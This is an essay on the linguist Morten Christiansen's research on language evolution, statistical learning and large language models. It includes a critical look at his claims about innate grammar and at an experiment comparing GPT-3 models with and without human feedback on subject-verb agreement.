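*Creating Language* (2016) connects three timescales. People process speech in fractions of a second, children learn a language over years, and languages change over centuries. What listeners can process limits what children learn, and that in turn limits which constructions survive.

The book also builds on an argument about children that Chater and Christiansen (2010) made in *Cognitive Science*. They argued that a child learning a language only has to reach the same conclusions as other speakers, who were once children with much the same brains, whereas a scientist studying nature has to discover facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Most people asked to continue the series 1, 2, 3 say 4, although infinitely many mathematical rules would give another number. If the aim is to agree with other people, the first guess is usually right. In their view,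 the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument makes learning a language look much harder than it is because it treats the child as a scientist.

Neither the 2008 article nor this argument explains how language began. Christina Behme had pointed out in her commentary that a theory in which constructions compete assumes people already have constructions. *The Language Game* (2022) offers an answer by comparing early language to charades, the party game in which players act out a title without speaking. Players have no agreed code, so they improvise gestures and rely on shared knowledge to make the meaning clear. If a gesture works, they can reuse it in later rounds, usually in a shorter form, until it means little to anyone who missed the earlier ones.

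One of the book's examples is the arrival of Captain James Cook's ship, the *Endeavour*, in Tierra del Fuego in January 1769. The crew met a group of Haush, hunter-gatherers who shared no words with them. Two of the Haush walked ahead of the others and sat down. When two of the visitors approached, the Haush stood up and threw away the sticks they were holding, which the visitors understood as a sign of peace. The two groups exchanged gifts, and three of the Haush went aboard the ship. Throwing away a stick has no fixed meaning, but both groups were wary and could see what it was likely to mean at that moment.

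Christiansen and Chater argue that languages grew out of countless improvised exchanges. Repetition turned improvised signals into conventions, and some of these gradually became grammar as later speakers used them, without anyone planning the change or needing to know it was happening. For example, English "going to" once described only movement, but it now also marks the future and is often shortened to "gonna".

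Charades explains how a community could build a language, but not why other apes have not done so. Mark Aronoff and colleagues had observed in 2008 that wild apes gesture but never seem to use gestures to represent objects or events. Jan Peter de Ruiter and Levinson proposed that humans first evolved a special ability to work out one another's intentions. Christiansen and Chater welcomed such proposals because such an ability is not grammar. But their theory then depends on a biological difference that they have not yet specified.

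Christiansen also edited *Language Evolution* (2003) with Simon Kirby, *Language Universals* (2009) with Chris Collins and Shimon Edelman, and *Cultural Evolution* (2013) with Peter Richerson.

### How the theory has moved since

Christiansen's early networks learned from a fixed set of sentences, and most research on statistical learning has likewise treated people as absorbing stable patterns. *Statistical Learning Subserves a Higher Purpose* (Frost, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025), which Christiansen co-wrote, compares such a learner to a sea sponge and proposes an octopus instead. Real speech changes with the speaker, accent and topic. The paper argues that statistical learning supplies a baseline of what is normal, and that its main use is to help people notice new patterns that depart from it. Fully predictable events and random noise both carry little information, so a good learner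 looks for something in between.

Their evidence includes the finding that readers adjust their eye movements after only a few words when all the words in a sentence are equally long. In another experiment, people searched for a target whose position predicted where the next one would appear. They learned the connection only if they had to press a key for both targets rather than just watch. These findings show that people adapt quickly and that their own actions affect what they learn, but not yet that the brain has separate systems for the baseline and for novelty. Frost and colleagues leave that question open.

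In his latest work, Christiansen and Yngwie Nielsen looked for signs that people store sequences of words as units even when those sequences aren't grammatical phrases. Linguists usually describe a sentence as a tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. In "she stopped in the middle of the road", the final "the" belongs with "road", so "in the middle of the" is not a complete branch of the tree. Nielsen and Christiansen used priming, the effect by which meeting a pattern once makes it easier to process or produce the next time. In a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2026, they reported that sequences which cut across the branches also show priming.

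Nielsen told SciTechDaily that the traditional rules of grammar therefore cannot capture everything people know about language structure. Christiansen went further, suggesting that flatter structures might be enough to explain language use in general. If so, human language would be much closer to animal communication than most linguists think.

The experiment supports Nielsen's statement better than Christiansen's suggestion, because people could store flat sequences and also build trees. Recent evidence suggests they do build trees. Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* describes a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which 372 speakers of Chinese, English or both had to work out which words to delete from a sentence. The speakers tended to delete complete branches of the tree, as did ChatGPT and other LLMs.

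## How did he come to write about large language models, and what does he claim?

Christiansen and Chater ended *The Language Game*, published in early 2022, by using LLMs to illustrate what machines lack. By October of that year, Christiansen was citing LLMs as evidence that children can learn grammar without an inborn one. In 2025, he and two colleagues added that human feedback changes how LLMs use language, and they compared that feedback to the reactions a child gets in conversation.

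### An epilogue and some poems

The book's epilogue is titled "Language Will Save Us from the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and keep improving beyond human control. In the epilogue, Christiansen and Chater discussed GPT-3, an LLM from the American company OpenAI that did not yet have a chat interface. They argued that GPT-3 imitates the charades of language without playing them, because it has no grasp of the world that players share. They concluded that we could learn little about human language from such models, and that people, who can play the game, had nothing to fear from them.

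Much of their evidence came from questions that made GPT-3 write nonsense. On The Jim Rutt Show, for example, Chater said that the model could correctly state how many eyes a spider has but would just as readily say how many eyes a foot has. Lacina (2025), a linguist at Masaryk University who reviewed the book, objects that one model's failures could not show that later models would fail too, and that current systems easily handle the book's questions. He is right about the examples, but the argument behind them, that nobody masters language without taking part in communication, does not depend on them. That argument does leave open what a machine would have to do to count as taking part.

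In April 2022 Christiansen discussed the book on a Cornell podcast. According to the episode summary by Speaking of Language (2022), he reassured listeners that they need not fear AI taking over the world, "or the field of poetry".

Christiansen had been trying to get GPT-3 to write poetry, with students, colleagues and a small grant. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the first results were disappointing because the model could not rhyme, whatever the team tried. Early in 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version it had adjusted with human feedback, partly to stop it producing racist, sexist or otherwise upsetting text. The new version could rhyme. Christiansen assumed that OpenAI had not intended this, and said he had no idea why it happened.

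The team then gave the model lines by Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson or Lord Byron and had it continue them. When Christiansen showed the results in talks and asked whether the poet or the machine had written them, audiences did about as well as chance. Even people from the humanities were sometimes sure of the wrong answer. These were lecture-room demonstrations rather than controlled experiments, and a colleague on the project who is a poet was less easily impressed. The rhyming matters more for Christiansen's own field, because human feedback had apparently brought out an ability that training on an enormous amount of text had not.

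### Three claims about grammar and learning

In October 2022 Christiansen and Contreras Kallens wrote an article for The Conversation, a website where academics explain research to the public. Its verdict on LLMs is very different from the epilogue's. GPT-3 did have something to teach about human language after all, because it had learned grammar. The article makes three claims, which need separate evidence:

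- LLMs show that a learner can pick up grammatical language without a built-in grammar.
- Children therefore need no innate grammar either.
- The models of the time understood little, if anything, of what they wrote.

The evidence for the claim about LLMs is strong. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly its units influence one another. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text containing hundreds of billions of words, and nobody programmed rules of grammar into it. Yet nearly everything it wrote was grammatical, even when it was false or absurd. In *Consequences of Language*, an April 2023 episode of Because Language, Christiansen remarked that this is also true of the examples critics choose to embarrass the models.

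Christiansen, Contreras Kallens and Kristensen-McLachlan had just made the same case to specialists in a 2023 letter to *Cognitive Science*, *Large Language Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language*. Earlier computer models, including Christiansen's own, could handle only small fragments of language. The three proposed using LLMs as full-scale models to measure how far statistical learning goes.

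Some critics reply that a large enough neural network can learn almost any pattern, so we can't learn anything about English from its success with the language. If they were right, LLMs should be just as good at learning languages that no human could speak. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 with invented "impossible" languages, and the models learned them less easily than English. That weakens the objection, although it doesn't show that the models can't learn such languages.

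### Does the same hold for children?

The article's inference from machines to children rests on the word "likewise". The models can learn to produce grammatical language from experience alone; likewise, Christiansen and Contreras Kallens suggest, children need no innate grammar. A single LLM is enough to refute the claim that no learner could get grammar from experience, but it cannot show how children do it. Daniel Midgley, who interviewed Christiansen for Because Language, defended the comparison by pointing out that aeroplanes and birds both fly, though aeroplanes don't flap their wings. But the analogy also shows the gap in the argument, because birds do flap their wings even though aeroplanes prove that flight doesn't require it.

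To show a similarity between people and LLMs, the article cites a study led by the neuroscientist Uri Hasson. People listening to a podcast story predicted the same next word as GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, nearly half the time. The listeners' brain activity also best matched predictions that drew on as many as 100 earlier words. This is good evidence that adults, like LLMs, predict words in context, but it doesn't show how adults acquired the grammar that helps them predict.

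Christiansen told Midgley that the 2023 letter dealt with only one argument for innate grammar, the poverty of the stimulus. He has since become more careful about linking the models to children. The 2022 article states that the new models "prove otherwise" to linguists who thought a built-in grammar necessary. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) calls LLMs proofs of concept whose success suggests that people can learn grammar this way too.

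The most common objection is that language models need far more data than children do. Christiansen estimates that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to 20,000 years of human experience with language. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz regard the child's ability to learn from so much less as the central mystery of language learning. They were answering the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's whole approach.

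Christiansen had two replies. One was a preliminary study in which GPT-2 was trained on only 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years, and still predicted people's guesses and brain activity well. At that rate, 20,000 years comes to 200 billion words, so the study used about 2,000 times less data. It helps his case less than it seems to, because children speak in well-formed sentences long before they are ten, and matching brain activity doesn't test grammar. The BabyLM results are better evidence for his point, because those models were tested on sentence judgments.

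His other reply was that a child's experience is richer than a model's, even if it contains fewer words. Children have bodies, live among the things people talk about and take part in conversations, while an LLM has only text. That may well explain how children learn language from fewer words. But a model that learned from text alone can't be evidence that these other sources of information provide what an innate grammar was supposed to provide.

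Christiansen's own theory raises another difficulty. It holds that the memory limits behind the Now-or-Never bottleneck shape how people learn, and Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs have no such limits. The models process a whole passage in parallel and retain vast amounts of their training text. An LLM may therefore find patterns that a child, who hears each sentence once, would miss.

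Work from 2025 has moved away from the question of whether LLMs settle the dispute. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) defends the middle position that LLMs are useful to linguists but are not a complete theory of language. It also points out that they do best in the standard, prestigious varieties of languages with internet-scale collections of text. Children learn small unwritten languages just as well as English, so Christiansen's proof of concept covers only part of what he wants to explain.

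*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) proposes using LLMs as stand-ins for theories that assume little inborn knowledge of language, even though the learners in those theories would differ from LLMs in important ways. Researchers could then check whether an LLM acquires a particular pattern from a particular body of text. This proposal is close to the programme of the 2023 letter. Checking for particular patterns is also a fairer test than general fluency, because a model can write fluent English and still miss the rare constructions on which arguments for innate grammar depend.

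### What human feedback changed

Hedvig Skirgård, a linguist who co-hosts Because Language, was not entirely convinced by the interview. She pointed out that children say things and then see whether they get what they want from their parents, which is very different from finding patterns in a collection of sentences. The 2025 paper is about this difference.

Followers of Chomsky have generally given feedback little or no role in learning a first language. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues answer that conversation provides it even when nobody corrects the child's grammar. A parent's nod shows that the child was understood, and a question about what the child meant gives the child a reason to try different words. They also cite experiments that Felicity Frinsel, Fabio Trecca and Christiansen published in 2024. Volunteers learned patterns like the choice between "Mary gave the book to John"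 and "Mary gave John the book" only if they got feedback on their answers. Feedback helped whether it confirmed right answers or pointed out wrong ones, and even when volunteers got it only some of the time.

LLMs get feedback of a kind through RLHF. A second model learns to predict how people rank answers, and developers use its predictions to adjust the LLM. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues propose treating an LLM trained only on text as an idealised statistical learner and RLHF as idealised feedback from a language community.

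To test how RLHF affects grammar, they used sentences from an earlier study by Tal Linzen and colleagues. The task was to continue a fragment such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". The right answer is "is", but people often choose "are" because the plural "cats" is closer to the verb. The researchers gave the same fragments to davinci, a GPT-3 model without RLHF, and to text-davinci-003, which was trained with it. They rescaled the results so that each column runs from 0, for the type of sentence with the most errors, to 1, for the type with the fewest.

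| Sentence | People | davinci (no RLHF) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog with the cats **is** | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The dog who ate the cakes **is** | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| The dogs who ate the cake **are** | 0.67 | 0 | among the highest |
| The dogs who ate the cakes **are** | about 0.85 | 0.08 | among the highest |

Davinci had no trouble with the sentence that misled people most, but it did badly on relative clauses, even when both nouns were plural. Across all sentence types, the correlation between its scores and the human ones was −0.04, effectively none. For text-davinci-003 the correlation was 0.86. But this more human-like model was less accurate on sentences like "The dog with the cats is", where its accuracy before rescaling was 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.97 for davinci.

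Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues welcome the model's additional mistakes because nobody had set out to teach it to make them. If RLHF only made a model more helpful, there would be no reason for its grammatical errors to become more like ours. The researchers suggest that the training text already contained these errors, that davinci seldom reproduced them, and that the people who ranked answers may have preferred some sentences containing them without noticing. A comparatively small amount of feedback would then have partly overridden patterns learned from a vast amount of text.

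The paper expresses doubt that feedback causes people to make these errors, since subject-verb agreement is a complicated mental process. So the experiment suggests that feedback can reshape a statistical learner's grammar, but it does not show that feedback shapes a child's grammar in the same way.

They also call the results preliminary. Each correlation uses nine data points, one for each of the eight sentence types and one for the fillers (ordinary sentences mixed in with the test items). By the standard formula, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.97 for the reported 0.86, and from −0.69 to 0.64 for the reported −0.04. Each model completed each sentence once, with its randomness switched off, so more runs would have added little, but more pairs of models would have helped a great deal.

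The comparison between the two models is the weakest part of the experiment. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues write that RLHF was "seemingly" the main difference between them. But text-davinci-003 belonged to OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 series, built on a newer base model trained on computer code as well as text. Any of these changes could have affected its grammar. The prompts also imitated the instructions given to human volunteers, and davinci, which had never learned to follow instructions, may have handled them badly. A convincing test would compare one model immediately before and after RLHF.

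The paper describes both people and LLMs as needing "alignment", by which it means fitting the way a community uses language. For most LLMs, that is contemporary American English. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend.

### Meaning, and life with chatbots

In 2022 and 2023, Christiansen said that LLMs do not understand what they write. He was judging GPT-3 and the first versions of ChatGPT. In April 2023 he said that, as far as anyone knew, such models had no separate representation of meaning, and he regretted that researchers could not look inside them to check. He also agreed that they miss much of what people do when they talk face to face. *Language Is More Than Text* (2023), a paper that discusses the letter, has that objection as its title.

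His later work gives LLMs more credit than the epilogue did, though it does not claim that they understand. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call LLMs one of the first working models with "a more-or-less complete suite of linguistic abilities". They also draw on a 2025 article by Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, "Distributional Semantics: Meaning through Culture and Interaction", for the view that an LLM blends the usage of many communities rather than representing any single person's language. It therefore captures part of a cultural system that people keep changing as they learn and communicate.

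On Because Language, Christiansen also talked about the effects of LLMs outside research. He was on a Cornell committee that was working out what they meant for education, and he thought ChatGPT could earn a student perhaps a B minus on many tests without the student learning anything. He warned of deliberate false information, bigoted language and the models' tendency to present made-up facts as certain. He also saw benefits. If a model wrote the first draft, people could spend more time revising, and those who have to write in a second language would be at less of a disadvantage. He compared LLMs to calculators, except that a calculator always gives the right answer, and said everyone would have to become more critical of what they read. He said he didn't know how it would all turn out.
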